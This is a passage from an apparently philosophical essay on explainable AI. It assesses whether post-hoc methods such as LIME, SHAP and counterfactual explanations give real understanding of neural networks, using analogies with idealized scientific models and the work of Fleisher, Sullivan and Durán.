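Here b allows for the space that the molecules occupy and a for their attraction, and both constants depend on the gas. For carbon dioxide, b is about 0.043 litres per mole and a is about 3.64 bar·litres² per mole². One mole at 300 kelvin, which is a warm room temperature, then has these pressures:

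| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation | Excess of the ideal gas law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.9 litres | 1.002 bar | 0.998 bar | 0.4% |
| 5 litres | 4.99 bar | 4.89 bar | 2% |
| 0.5 litres | 49.9 bar | 40.0 bar | 25% |

At 24.9 litres the gas is at about atmospheric pressure, and the molecules are so far apart that their size and attraction hardly matter. The simple law is almost exactly right at this volume, and students who learn it come to understand something about gases, but it is badly wrong at 0.5 litres.

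A LIME model is likewise much simpler than the network. It is a linear equation that a person could work out on paper, and engineers usually present it as a bar chart or a photograph with the unimportant parts greyed out. It also fails in a similar way. In the loan example, it was nearly right for an applicant close to the original case and far off for a distant one.

There is a mathematical reason for the resemblance. For one mole of gas, physicists can write the pressure as a series of corrections to the ideal gas law:

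PV/RT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

The ideal gas law keeps only the first term, 1. With the constants above, B is about −0.10 litres, so the next term lowers the pressure by 0.4 per cent at 24.9 litres and by about a fifth at 0.5 litres. LIME's model of the loan network also keeps only the first terms of a longer expression. It omits the product of the two nudges, d₁·d₂, which is tiny near the applicant and grows with distance.

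### Flagging what makes no difference

Simplicity alone is a weak sign, since anyone can make up a simple model that is false. Flagging is more informative. The ideal gas law sets the effect of molecular attraction to zero, which is so obviously false that a competent physicist doesn't take it literally and instead correctly infers that attraction makes no important difference to the pressure. Fleisher takes this idea from Elgin and the philosopher Michael Strevens.

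LIME does something similar when it gives a feature a weight of zero. If it greys out everything in a photograph except the cat's face, a user can infer that the rest of the picture hardly affected the output "cat". The grey areas misrepresent the network, which uses every pixel in its calculation. But the user still learns which part of the picture mattered most, as the students did when they saw from LIME's explanations that the wolf classifier relied on snow.

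Fleisher discusses a difference between idealizing in physics and greying out a patch of a photograph. In physics, attraction can be weaker or stronger, so zero attraction is the end of a continuous range, and physicists can derive the idealized model from the fuller one as a special case. A greyed-out patch isn't related to the original photograph in this way. Fleisher replies that Strevens doesn't require this relationship, and he gives examples of flagging without it, such as computer models of many interacting agents.

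An explanation may correctly flag what a network didn't use and still leave out most of what people want to know. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps of the regions that influenced a network's response to a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the picture the network didn't use but not what it did with the rest, so they can't explain why it would assign one label rather than the other. By Fleisher's definition, someone who saw only these maps would grasp very little of the relevant causal pattern.

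### Focusing on one pattern

Some idealizations distort factors that do make a difference. Potochnik's example is a model of vampire bats, which have to feed every night. When a bat comes back hungry, others give it regurgitated blood from their own meals, and it is puzzling that natural selection would favour giving food away. In 1984 Gerald Wilkinson showed that a game called the iterated prisoner's dilemma helps explain this behaviour.

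In each round of the game, each of two bats can give blood to the other. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a bat loses 1 unit when it gives blood and gains 4 when it receives blood. In a single round, a bat does best by taking and not giving. But suppose that two bats meet for ten rounds, and that some bats give in the first round and then copy their partner's previous move. Two such bats each gain 3 per round, or 30 over the ten rounds. A bat that never gives gains 4 from such a partner in the first round and nothing after that.

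If a fraction p of the bats return favours and pairs form at random, the bats that return favours gain 31p − 1 on average, while those that never give gain 4p. Returning favours therefore gives the higher average gain when p is greater than 1/27. The model assumes that the population is infinite, so random effects average out, and that it reproduces asexually, so offspring copy their parents exactly. Under these assumptions, the more successful strategy is certain to spread.

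Both assumptions are far from true of bats, and the factors they ignore matter. In a real colony, the first few bats that return favours might starve through bad luck, and sexual reproduction reshuffles genes. Biologists leave these factors out because their effects would hide the pattern they want to see, the long-term benefit of returning favours.

Fleisher finds the same kind of idealization in LIME's restriction to cases close to the original. LIME gives little or no weight to a feature that would change the output only if the feature itself changed enormously. An applicant may learn from LIME that a slightly higher income would get her the loan, but not that a huge change in the number and size of her existing loans would too. Fleisher defends this omission on the grounds that the applicant is more likely to be able to make small changes. In a conference abstract, *Idealization and Explainable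 AI*, he adds that the appropriate idealizations depend on the network and the audience.

This defence creates a problem for flagging. In the gas law, setting attraction to zero indicates that attraction hardly matters, but the bat model omits sexual reproduction, which matters a great deal. Scientists can tell these omissions apart because they know about molecules and bats. A zero in a LIME report may be either kind of omission, and the applicant can't tell which, because she sees only that her existing loans are not on the chart.

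LIME can also leave out a feature because of the limit on how many features it may use. Suppose that a network's score is the average of twenty equally important inputs and that the limit is five. LIME will then show five inputs and omit fifteen that matter just as much. Fleisher points out that LIME indicates when it cannot find a reasonably faithful model. The warning would be clear in this case, because the five inputs account for only about a quarter of the variation in the scores if the altered copies switch the inputs on and off independently. But the warning only helps readers of the chart if someone includes it.

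### Bad models with the same signs

Fleisher describes simplification, flagging and focus as defeasible evidence, which other evidence can outweigh. He expects people to consider them alongside the usual signs of a good model, such as accurate predictions. Rudin's rule about race shows that even this combination isn't enough. The rule is very simple, flags age and criminal history as unimportant by leaving them out, and focuses attention on a single pattern. It also predicts the network's outputs fairly well, but it is a bad explanation because the network doesn't use race.

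If someone changes the race in a defendant's file but leaves his age and record the same, the network's output does not change. Rudin's rule therefore contains no causal pattern in Fleisher's sense, and by his definition it gives nobody understanding. Fleisher's definition is right about the rule, but his three signs, even together with accurate predictions, wrongly suggest that it does give understanding.

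LIME comes much closer than the journalists' model to the experiments that Potochnik's notion of a causal pattern requires, because it alters the inputs itself and records what the network does. The journalists fitted their model to the scores of actual defendants, whose race, age and records were already correlated. If the network doesn't receive race as an input, LIME cannot give race any weight. Durán objects that nobody has spelled out the formal connection between an explanation model and its network that would justify inferences from one to the other, and Knoks and Raleigh add that mere similarities are too easy to find. Rudin's rule has that kind of similarity to its target, but a model is much less likely to match a network's responses to deliberate changes by accident.

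Fleisher's examples also don't justify rejecting premise 3, which says that a model with both faults *probably* gives no significant understanding. The gas law and the bat model are two of science's successes, and a few successes don't refute a claim about what is probable. They do show that the two faults cannot be the whole reason for expecting failure. To show that LIME usually succeeds, Fleisher would need a record of its successes. He admits that these successes may be rare at present, because different methods often disagree about which features mattered and some are easy to fool. In his talk *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization* (2023), he counts the disagreements among the biggest problems for explanation methods.

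Sullivan (2024) similarly objects in *SIDEs* that Fleisher argues at the level of ideals, so he shows what methods such as LIME aim for but not whether they achieve it. The criticism is fair, but Fleisher claims only that there is no objection in principle to explanation methods. His examples are enough to answer the objection that an explanation model can't give understanding because it is a different and imperfect model.

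### Knowing what a model leaves out

Knoks and Raleigh's worry that nobody knows what an explanation model leaves out is still a problem for Fleisher's analogy:

1. To know when a simplified model is safe to use, people need some idea of what it leaves out and when that would matter.
2. Scientists have this for their usual targets, because they know about the target independently of the simplified model and choose what to omit.
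3. Nobody has such independent knowledge of how an opaque network turns its inputs into outputs.
4. So people cannot tell when an explanation model of the network is safe to use.

Sullivan explains that physicists can derive a series of corrections to the ideal gas law from statistical mechanics, to whatever precision they like, and can check that the later terms become vanishingly small at low pressure and high temperature. They can therefore calculate, without measuring anything, that the law is off by about 2 per cent at 5 litres, and they know that they should use another equation at high pressures. Engineers who use LIME on a large network know that the network isn't linear, but they can't calculate from this how far off LIME's linear model will be.

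Fleisher considers a related doubt about how anyone can be sure that an explanation model isn't just a plausible story when nobody fully understands the original. He replies that scientists are in roughly the same position. They can understand the evolution of bats, the climate or subatomic particles only through models, and they trust those models because the models predict and explain well. This is broadly true, but the bat model is a poor example of ignorance. Biologists can't list everything that affected the evolution of food-sharing, but they knew before they built the model that colonies are finite and that bats reproduce sexually.

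The history of the gas law provides a better reply, because it casts doubt on premise 1. The law dates from 1834, and Boyle's simpler law from the 1660s. In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault measured how real gases depart from Boyle's law, but Johannes van der Waals did not publish his equation until 1873. By comparing the law with actual gases under many conditions, scientists could therefore find out where it failed, and by how much, before they had a good account of what it left out.

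Engineers can do the same with an explanation model, and more easily. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* argues that approximations can give understanding as long as people maintain an "awareness of departure", knowing where and how an explanation differs from the truth. It recommends stating the conditions under which an interpretation holds, and notes that people can examine an AI system far more systematically than a human expert's mind. Suppose an engineer makes 1,000 new altered copies of a case at random, and LIME's model closely matches the network on all of them. She can then be about 95 per cent confident that the model fails to match closely on fewer than 0.3 per cent of such copies, even if she doesn't know what it leaves out.

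This weakens the objection considerably, but two differences from the gas law remain. First, her result covers only copies made in the same way. If they are photographs with grey patches, she still doesn't know how well the model would match the network on a slightly different real photograph. Second, a mole of carbon dioxide has only two quantities to vary, such as volume and temperature, so physicists could chart the errors once and use the chart for every sample of the gas. A photograph divided into 50 patches has about 10¹⁵ combinations of visible and hidden patches. A random sample of these gives a good estimate of how often the model fails but may miss a rare and large failure. LIME also builds a new model for each case, so somebody has to find the limits again every time.

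How well an explanation works also depends on what its audience knows. Sullivan says the gas law succeeds as an idealization mainly because its users know enough physics to see which parts are idealized. Flagging depends on this knowledge, since a reader who doesn't recognise a zero as false can't take it as a signal. The engineer with her 1,000 copies knows how far to trust the LIME model, but a loan applicant who gets only the bar chart doesn't know that it holds only for small changes, or how small they must be.

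## How to tell a useful idealization from a misleading one

In 2021, the Dutch public health institute RIVM built a model of how nitrogen pollution spreads. To reduce computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as travelling only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. For a nature reserve 8 kilometres from both a motorway and a farm, the model would attribute no nitrogen to the motorway, however heavy the traffic. The modellers later removed the limit because it attributed too much of the pollution to farms.

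Sullivan compares this model with the ideal gas law. Both contain deliberate falsehoods that make the calculation easier, but only the gas law is a success. She proposes a framework called SIDEs ("separating idealization from deceptive explanations") for determining whether explanation methods resemble the gas law or the unsuccessful model.

### The stages of SIDEs

Sullivan starts from a 2007 proposal by Michael Weisberg to classify idealizations by what scientists do when they idealize, which values guide them and how they justify it. She adds a stage at each end, because explanation methods serve more purposes than scientific models do and have a less expert audience. An evaluation then covers:

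1. Purpose: what people need the explanation for, such as understanding a decision, contesting it or finding faults in the network.
2. Idealization practice: the way of simplifying, and the reasons for thinking that it suits the purpose.
3. Ideals: the values behind the practice, such as simplicity.
4. Rules: tests that show whether a particular explanation model lives up to the ideals.
5. User-facing explanations: what people actually see, and whether they recognise its limits.

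An idealization succeeds if it meets the standard at every stage and the stages fit together. The 5-kilometre limit was poorly suited to dividing responsibility between roads and farms, but it would have mattered much less to someone who only wanted to know how much nitrogen lands beside a motorway.

LIME has a problem at the first stage because its purpose, helping people decide whether to trust a classifier, is too vague to determine what it may leave out. Sullivan points out that trust can mean different things. Patients often trust a diagnosis without understanding it, whereas in other settings people trust a decision only once they can follow the reasoning. An explanation that reassures a patient may therefore be useless to an engineer.

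### Minimalist idealization and its rules

Sullivan assesses LIME and SHAP at the later stages against the practice of minimalist idealization. On the philosopher Michael Strevens's account of this practice, a model may distort only what makes no difference to the thing it explains. Suppose a brick breaks a window. A physicist can deduce this from the brick's mass and speed, the strength of the glass and the laws of mechanics. The deduction still works if she leaves out the brick's colour, so the colour makes no difference, but it fails if she leaves out the speed. The difference-makers are the factors that remain once she has removed everything the deduction can do without.

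Explanation methods seem to have a similar aim, since they are supposed to pick out the few features that led to a decision. Sullivan considers three ways to test whether they succeed. With *h* for the network and *g* for the explanation model, they are:

- Map: g(x) = h(x) for all x. The explanation model gives the same output as the network for every input.
- Elimination: h(x − Y) = h(x) for every subset Y of I. Here I is the set of features that *g* treats as irrelevant, and x − Y is the case x with the features in Y removed. The network's decision has to stay the same whichever of these features someone removes.
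- Prob: P(rule(x)) > t. One of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold t.

Elimination covers every subset of the features because removing several together can conceal their effects. The "exclusive or" network described earlier outputs 0 when both inputs are 1. Changing both inputs to 0 leaves the output at 0, but changing only one makes it 1, so both inputs are relevant.

### A loan with two routes to approval

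Suppose a bank's network approves a loan if the applicant either has a sufficient income and at least two years in the same job, or has a guarantor who will repay the loan if the applicant doesn't. Somebody explains the network with a simpler rule that includes only income and time in the job, which treats the guarantor as irrelevant.

| Applicant has | Network's decision | "A and B" predicts | Network's decision without C |
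|---|---|---|---|
| none | refusal | refusal | refusal |
| A | refusal | refusal | refusal |
| B | refusal | refusal | refusal |
| A, B | loan | loan | loan |
| C | loan | refusal | refusal |
| A, C | loan | refusal | refusal |
| B, C | loan | refusal | refusal |
| A, B, C | loan | loan | loan |

The explanation matches the network on five of the eight combinations, so it fails the map test. But it passes the elimination test for the applicant with all three, because she would still get the loan without her guarantor, and fails that test for the applicant who has only a guarantor.

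It also passes for the first three applicants, which exposes a weakness in the rule. They have no guarantor, so removing C can't change the decision, yet each would have got the loan by finding one. For people the bank refuses, a better rule would require that the decision stay the same when someone adds or removes the supposedly irrelevant features. Under that rule, "A and B" passes only for the two of the eight applicants who have both A and B.

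Whether the explanation satisfies prob, the probabilistic version of map, depends on who applies. Suppose 10 per cent of applicants have a guarantor, half have A, half have B, and the three are independent. The explanation is then wrong only for people with a guarantor who lack A or B, who make up 0.10 × 0.75 = 7.5 per cent of applicants. It agrees with the network for the other 92.5 per cent, which satisfies prob at a threshold of 90 per cent. But the network approves only 32.5 per cent of applicants, and the explanation wrongly predicts a refusal for nearly a quarter of those. Sullivan thinks that a probabilistic rule may be good enough for finding faults in a network, but that applicants usually want the actual reason for a decision rather than the most probable one.

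High agreement can mislead in another way. Suppose guarantors have to sign in person, so applicants with a guarantor apply at a branch (D) and everybody else applies online. The explanation "(A and B) or D" then agrees with the network on every case in the bank's records. For an applicant with only C and D, the explanation treats C as irrelevant, but the network refuses the loan if we remove C, so the explanation fails elimination. Someone without a guarantor who believed the explanation might travel to a branch expecting approval and be refused. *How do I fool you?* (2019) makes the general point that when features are correlated, an explanation can match a network perfectly while using entirely different features.

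Sullivan concludes that a method may have to satisfy both map and elimination. This is true if map covers only the cases in the records. If it covers every possible input, including branch applicants without guarantors, elimination follows from it. Suppose that *g* and *h* agree on all inputs and *g* doesn't use the features in Y. Then

h(x − Y) = g(x − Y) = g(x) = h(x)

The two rules therefore differ mainly in which inputs someone has to try. Elimination requires inventing inputs close to a real one, while testing a map usually relies on the inputs already available.

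### The evidence up to 2024

Researchers have often tested the probabilistic form of map because they only need to count matching outputs. In *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) trained a five-layer network to diagnose depression from the records of about 33,000 people. They then compared several ways of approximating the network with if-then rules. Their method, MUSE, matched about 80 per cent of the network's outputs with an average of ten conditions per rule, while the other methods needed at least 20 to do as well. Sullivan reports that the best method approached 85 per cent and that LIME often scored lower. But the comparison used a variant of LIME that fits rules instead of linear functions, so it is weak evidence about standard LIME.

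Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested whether people could use the explanations, in a study with 33 participants. Those who saw MUSE's rules answered 94.5 per cent of the questions about the network correctly. However, the researchers marked the answers against the rules rather than the network, so the study doesn't show how well the participants understood the network.

Explanations can also fail because someone deliberately manipulates them. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that the owner of a classifier that decides purely by race can make both methods produce innocuous explanations of it. Sullivan takes such results to suggest that LIME and SHAP do not robustly satisfy elimination. This vulnerability matters a great deal to a regulator inspecting a bank's network, since the bank may have a motive to deceive. The results don't show how often the methods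 mislead people about networks that nobody has tampered with.

Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) prove that users of SHAP may do no better than random guessing on questions such as whether a small increase in an input would raise the network's output. Their impossibility theorems apply even to networks that nobody has tampered with. The theorems hold for rich enough classes of networks and for any method that meets two conditions. Its scores must add up to the difference between the network's output and a baseline, and its scores for the sum of two networks must equal the sums of their separate scores.

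SHAP can fail to answer such a question even in a simple case. Suppose two networks have one input, income, spread evenly between 0 and 1. One outputs the income x and the other outputs 1 − x. For an applicant with an income of 0.5, both output 0.5, which is also the average output of each, so SHAP gives income a score of zero in both cases. Yet a slightly higher income raises the first network's output and lowers the second's. The theorems show that such failures can happen, but not how often they do. For people who know exactly what they want to find out, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest querying the network repeatedly about that. In this example, one more query, with a slightly higher income, is enough.

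### Newer tests of faithfulness

Sullivan wrote in 2024 that she knew of no experimental test of elimination, but computer scientists already had something close to one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says that researchers have measured faithfulness in "several inequivalent ways" and describes two measures that DeYoung and colleagues set out in 2020. To measure sufficiency, researchers keep only the features that an explanation ranks highest and record how far the network's output falls. To measure comprehensiveness, they remove those features instead. If the explanation is good, the output should fall very little in the first test and a lot in the second.

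Sufficiency is a weaker form of elimination, because researchers remove all the low-ranked features at once instead of trying every subset, which is rarely possible. If an explanation highlights five of a photograph's 50 patches, the other 45 have about 35 trillion subsets.

The two measures can conflict. For the loan applicant with A, B and C, the explanation "A and B" gets a perfect score on sufficiency, since her income and job are enough for the loan. It gets the worst possible score on comprehensiveness, because the guarantor still secures the loan after we remove her income and job. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares sufficiency and comprehensiveness with a third measure, infidelity, and reports that such criteria disagree. Infidelity is low when an explanation's scores closely approximate local changes in the network's output.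 A developer who reports only one of the three measures can therefore make a method look better than it would on the others.

The results of all these tests also depend on what replaces a removed feature, as they do when part of a photograph is replaced with a grey or blurred patch. In the earlier loan network, with its limit of 0.5, an applicant with an income of 1 and a record of 0.6 gets the loan. Suppose an explanation treats her record as irrelevant. If we replace it with the average record, 0.5, she still gets the loan and the explanation passes. If we replace it with 0, she doesn't, and the explanation fails. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the choice of replacement strongly affects which explanation methods score best in tests that remove or restore features.

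Some replacements also produce inputs unlike any in the network's training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore defines faithfulness by two conditions. The explanation's scores must predict the effects of certain interventions within a set tolerance, and training must have prepared the network for those interventions, for instance by including partly masked inputs. Methods that alter inputs fail the second condition. The solution is to train networks differently, so it doesn't help explain existing ones.

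The second condition creates a difficulty for elimination. In the bank's records, every applicant with a guarantor applied at a branch, so real cases can't show whether the network uses C or D. Testing an invented applicant with only one of these features would answer the question for a network that follows a simple logical rule, but a real network's response might have little to do with how it treats ordinary applicants. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing replacements that could plausibly occur, but none exists when two features always go together.

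*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests SHAP more directly, on features inside a network. The 116 features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features. The researchers changed each feature artificially, measured the effect and compared it with SHAP's scores. The scores for importance correlated with the measured effects at 0.26 in the first version of the experiment and 0.28 in the second, where 1 would be a perfect match. SHAP did not significantly predict the direction of the effect in either version, but the weights of a simple linear classifier did in the first, with a correlation of 0.41. SHAP performed poorly here, but it is usually used to score inputs such as income, and it may do better or worse on those.

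### Counterfactual explanations

Sullivan argues that counterfactual explanations involve idealization even though they don't approximate the network. Many changes would reverse a typical decision, and a method has to select a few and leave out the rest. Whether the selection is good depends on its purpose, and she finds that researchers often confuse understanding a decision with getting a different one next time, which is known as recourse.

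Suppose the bank refuses an applicant who has been in her job for two years (B) but earns too little and has no guarantor. The counterfactual "with a sufficient income, you would have got the loan" is true of the network. She moves to a better-paid job and applies again, but the bank refuses her because she has only just started and no longer meets B. The counterfactual treats income and time in the job as independent. That is correct in an account of the network, which treats them the same way, but it made the counterfactual bad advice, because changing jobs to raise her income also reset her time in the job.

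Sullivan argues that a recourse method needs a structural causal model, which represents how changing one feature changes the others. She thinks such models are far from attainable, and cites a survey in which Karimi and colleagues found that most recourse methods don't even aim for one. These methods fail as idealizations by her standards. She is more hopeful about another proposal from Karimi's group, which uses probabilities because people's causal knowledge is imperfect.

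The opposite mistake is to present advice as an explanation of the decision. If an applicant's race was the main cause of a bank's refusal, useful advice will not mention it, since she can't change her race. Leaving it out is legitimate if the bank clearly presents the message as advice, but conceals discrimination if the bank presents the message as the reason for the refusal. Sullivan and Philippe Verreault-Julien suggest calling such advice "recommendations".

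She adds that researchers often evaluate recourse methods by asking whether users can predict the network's decisions, when they should ask whether users find the suggested changes feasible. That is a better test, but the applicant who changed jobs would have called the suggestion feasible. Researchers can tell whether the advice was good only by finding out what happened when the applicant followed it.

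### When methods disagree

Sullivan and Fleisher both discuss what Krishna and colleagues (2022) named the disagreement problem. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists about how they compare explanations, then measured how often different methods conflict. They found that the methods often disagreed about the same output, and that practitioners tended to resolve these disagreements with rules of thumb. The loan applicant's case is an example of the problem, since LIME ranked the repayment record first while SHAP attributed the output entirely to income.

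Fleisher thinks that treating explanation methods as idealized models can partly alleviate the problem. In *Idealization and Explainable AI* he suggests choosing a method whose idealizations suit the network and the audience. This suggests that methods may disagree because they idealize differently. LIME leaves out how the network behaves on inputs far from the applicant's, and SHAP compares her with an average. Their rankings conflict only if someone takes both as answers to the same question about which input is more important.

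Differences in idealization explain some disagreements but not others. One way to tell which is to state each explanation as a claim about the network and check whether both claims can be true. LIME's claim about slopes and SHAP's claim about averages are both true of the loan network. "(A and B) or C" and "(A and B) or D" can't both describe how a network decides, so at least one is wrong. If LIME ranks the features differently in two runs on the same case, differences in idealization can't be the reason, because both runs use the same idealizations.

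Sullivan also suggests that engineers could use LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals together, without requiring any one of them to satisfy all the rules. Scientists sometimes use several incompatible models of one thing, a practice that Weisberg calls multiple-model idealization. Chemists, for example, use two theories of bonding with conflicting assumptions because each is good for different problems. It is also harder to manipulate the results of several methods than of one. But Sullivan acknowledges that nobody has a rule for combining conflicting explanations and that people who receive several may just be confused, so she thinks the practice may suit only engineers who audit networks. Even for them, agreement between LIME and SHAP is weaker evidence than it looks, since both rely on altered inputs and can go wrong for the same reason.

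Having several acceptable explanations also makes abuse easier. For the applicant with A, B and C, "A and B" passes elimination, and so does "C", because her guarantor alone would have secured the loan. Suppose instead that C means being related to one of the bank's directors. The bank could tell every relative who also has a good income and a steady job that these were the reasons for the loan, and no elimination test would show anything wrong. Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh use the term "explanation hacking" for exploiting a method's flexibility to show people only explanations they will find agreeable. *How do I fool you?* describes a way to automate this by adapting MUSE to prefer features that users consider relevant and omit those they consider problematic.

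### Whether minimalism is the right standard

Sullivan finds "widespread idealization failure" among current explanation methods. The finding is conditional, since she adopts minimalism only as a working hypothesis. It is also indirect, because she inferred that LIME and SHAP fail from their imperfect agreement with networks and from successful attacks, without running elimination tests on them.

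LIME could fail Sullivan's test and still be an idealization in Fleisher's sense. Sullivan describes him as arguing that feature importance methods are minimalist, but one of his three marks of idealization is that a model may deliberately leave out real difference-makers to focus on one pattern. The vampire bat model leaves out sexual reproduction in this way. A strict minimalist would have to reject that model as an explanation of why bats share food, which most biologists would be unwilling to do. But it is hard to say which omissions the more permissive standard rules out. The nitrogen modellers, for example, could have defended their omissions by claiming that they were focusing on farms.

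Minimalism also works best when only a few factors matter. When a network averages twenty equally important inputs, as in the earlier example, a simple explanation has to leave out some of the difference-makers. In the loan example, if the best explanation is the one with the fewest features, "C" beats "A and B". But if the bank had recorded income and time in the job as a single feature, "financially secure", the two explanations would be equally short. The number of features an explanation needs therefore depends partly on how someone designed the form. Researchers who look for circuits inside networks face a similar problem, because the explanations they find may not be unique.

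Sullivan wonders whether explanation methods idealize in a way unprecedented in science. Scientists usually ignore local details to find something general, whereas LIME distorts a network's general behaviour to describe it near one case. She suggests this may be a practice of "hasty generalization", and insists that its defenders would have to justify it, not just declare it legitimate.

Elimination is a sensible test for someone who wants to know what was enough to secure her loan, but a poor one for an auditor checking whether the bank favours directors' relatives. The auditor needs only one applicant whose decision changes when she alters that fact alone. The rule "A and B" agrees with the network 92.5 per cent of the time and passes elimination for every applicant with a good income and a steady job, but it gives her no reason to look for such a case.

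## Whether proven reliability makes explanation unnecessary

If explanation methods are so hard to get right, people might do better to ignore them and check how often a network is correct. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it worked. Durán has made the fullest case for treating networks the same way. He argues that explanation models usually don't explain networks, and that people can be justified in trusting a network without them.

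### Durán's demand for a formal connection

Durán (2021), in *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)*, separates the structure of an explanation from its pragmatics. The structure consists of the thing to be explained, the facts that explain it and the relation between them. In the loan example, the thing to be explained is the applicant's score of 0.40. The facts are her income of 0.8, her repayment record of 0.5 and the network's rule of multiplying them, and the relation is the calculation of the score from these facts. The pragmatics are who receives the explanation and in what context. A bank might describe the multiplication to an engineer and mention only the repayment record to the applicant, but this choice doesn't affect whether the underlying explanation is good.

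A post-hoc method complicates the structure because it offers facts about one thing, the explanation model, to explain the output of another, the network. As Knoks and Raleigh report it, Durán's argument is roughly this:

1. A post-hoc method tells people about the network only by way of an explanation model.
2. What people learn from the explanation model applies to the network only if a formal relation, such as isomorphism or similarity, connects the two.
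3. Nobody ever spells out this relation.
4. So nobody has grounds for claiming that these methods explain networks.

Premise 3 is too strong. LIME's formula defines the intended relation, a small weighted gap between the simple model's scores and the network's near one case. SHAP's contributions add up exactly to the difference between the network's output and its average. But users usually lack evidence that the relation is close enough in their own case to support the conclusion they want to draw.

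Premise 2 requires too little. Two structures are isomorphic if we can pair their elements one to one so that every relation among the elements of one also holds among their partners in the other. Knoks and Raleigh answer that such relations are "too cheap and abundant" unless Durán says more about them. Suppose a network gives four applicants different scores and the four also wear different shoe sizes. We can pair the highest score with the largest shoe size, the next highest with the next largest, and so on. The order of the scores is therefore isomorphic to the order of the shoe sizes, but the shoe sizes don't explain the scores.

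We can rule this case out by requiring that each person's score be paired with their own shoe size, and that the match still hold when someone changes the inputs. LIME's model of the loan network meets this stricter requirement near the applicant, because a small change in her income or record changes both scores by almost the same amount.

Durán's own comparison with Ptolemy suggests that the relation also has to be of the right kind. Seen from the earth, Mars usually drifts eastwards against the stars, but about every 26 months it moves backwards for some weeks. Ptolemy put Mars on a small circle whose centre travels around the earth on a larger one. In fact, Mars only seems to turn back because the earth overtakes it on a faster inner orbit. If all orbits were perfect circles and all speeds constant, the two accounts would give the same directions at every moment. Let E(t) and M(t) be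 the positions of the earth and Mars as seen from the sun. An observer on the earth then sees Mars in the direction

M(t) − E(t) = M(t) + (−E(t))

On the right-hand side, M(t) traces Ptolemy's large circle and −E(t) traces his small one. The small circle therefore reproduces the earth's own orbit, and in the model Mars goes round it once a year. In this simplified case, a precise formal relation connects Ptolemy's model with the solar system, but the model still gives the wrong reason for the backward motion. Durán is right that an accurate model can fail to explain, but a formal relation prevents this only if it also captures what depends on what.

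### Whether to trust the explanation method more than the network

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, also question the evidence that explanation methods provide. Suppose a network classifies a mole as a melanoma, and an explanation method produces a heat map that highlights the mole's ragged edge. The doctor now believes that the network responded to the edge, but her only evidence is a picture from a second program, whose calculations she can't follow any better than the network's. For all she knows, the second program ignored an important variable. A third program that explained the second would raise the same doubt. Durán and Jongsma call this the "algorithm regress" in *Response to our reviewers* (2021).

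Durán and Jongsma are right that a heat map is no evidence of its own accuracy, but the regress ends as soon as somebody checks the explanation from outside. An engineer can alter the edge of the mole in the photograph and see whether the network's output changes, without knowing how the second program drew its map. Durán and Jongsma can hardly object to this, because they want people to trust networks on outside evidence. If a record of successful tests can justify trust in an opaque network, it can also justify trust in an opaque explanation method. Their argument does show that explanation methods need such a record, and many lack one.

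### Computational reliabilism

In 1979, the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. For example, people are justified in believing what they see in good light, even if they know nothing about the retina. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applied this view to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. On this view, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if a reliable process produced them, even if nobody can check every step.

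Under this definition, the next results of a reliable process are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable process that has been right so far by luck. For example, a working clock and a stopped clock may both be right at noon, but only the working one is likely to be right at one o'clock.

The difficulty is to tell which kind of clock one has. Durán and Formanek propose four indicators of reliability, which Durán and Jongsma apply to medicine. One of their examples is an imaginary system that calculates doses of chemotherapy:

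- Verification and validation: developers compare the system's results with known solutions (verification) and with experimental data (validation), such as how patients responded to earlier doses.
- Robustness analysis: researchers find out whether a result depends on some questionable feature of the model, for instance by varying its assumptions.
- History of use: they look at where similar methods have succeeded and failed.
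- Expert knowledge: specialists judge whether the system and its recommendations make sense.

Durán and Jongsma don't regard the list as complete. They told their critics that measures of a network's uncertainty could be another indicator, and that different indicators justify different degrees of trust. They also add transparency, which they call necessary but not sufficient for establishing reliability. This is hard to reconcile with their claim, in the same paper, that computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency. Treating an explanation as one useful piece of evidence among others would be more consistent.

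Reliability in this sense is more than a high test score. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) now sorts its indicators into technical performance, the practices of computer-based science and the social construction of reliability. He gives the example of a network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions. The network had an AUC of 0.954, which means that, given one photograph of each kind, it would rate the criminal's as more likely to show a criminal about 95 per cent of the time. Durán takes the figure to be the share of faces classified correctly, which AUC does not measure. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which they took as evidence that the original result was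 genuine.

The control with random labels makes it unlikely that the network did well by chance, but the two sets of photographs may still have differed in some way that has nothing to do with crime. Durán judges the network unreliable despite its score. He notes that developers can produce high accuracy by selecting data and settings, and that Ptolemy's model also predicted well. This judgment makes his theory more plausible but harder to apply, because somebody has to weigh the score of 0.954 against the other indicators, and Durán and Jongsma admit that they have not ranked them.

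They also distinguish being justified in believing an output from being justified in acting on it. Suppose a reliable system predicts that a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups accept the prediction and put the baby's safety first. They disagree about which risk to take, and a more detailed account of the network would not settle that.

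### Opaque methods in black hole imaging

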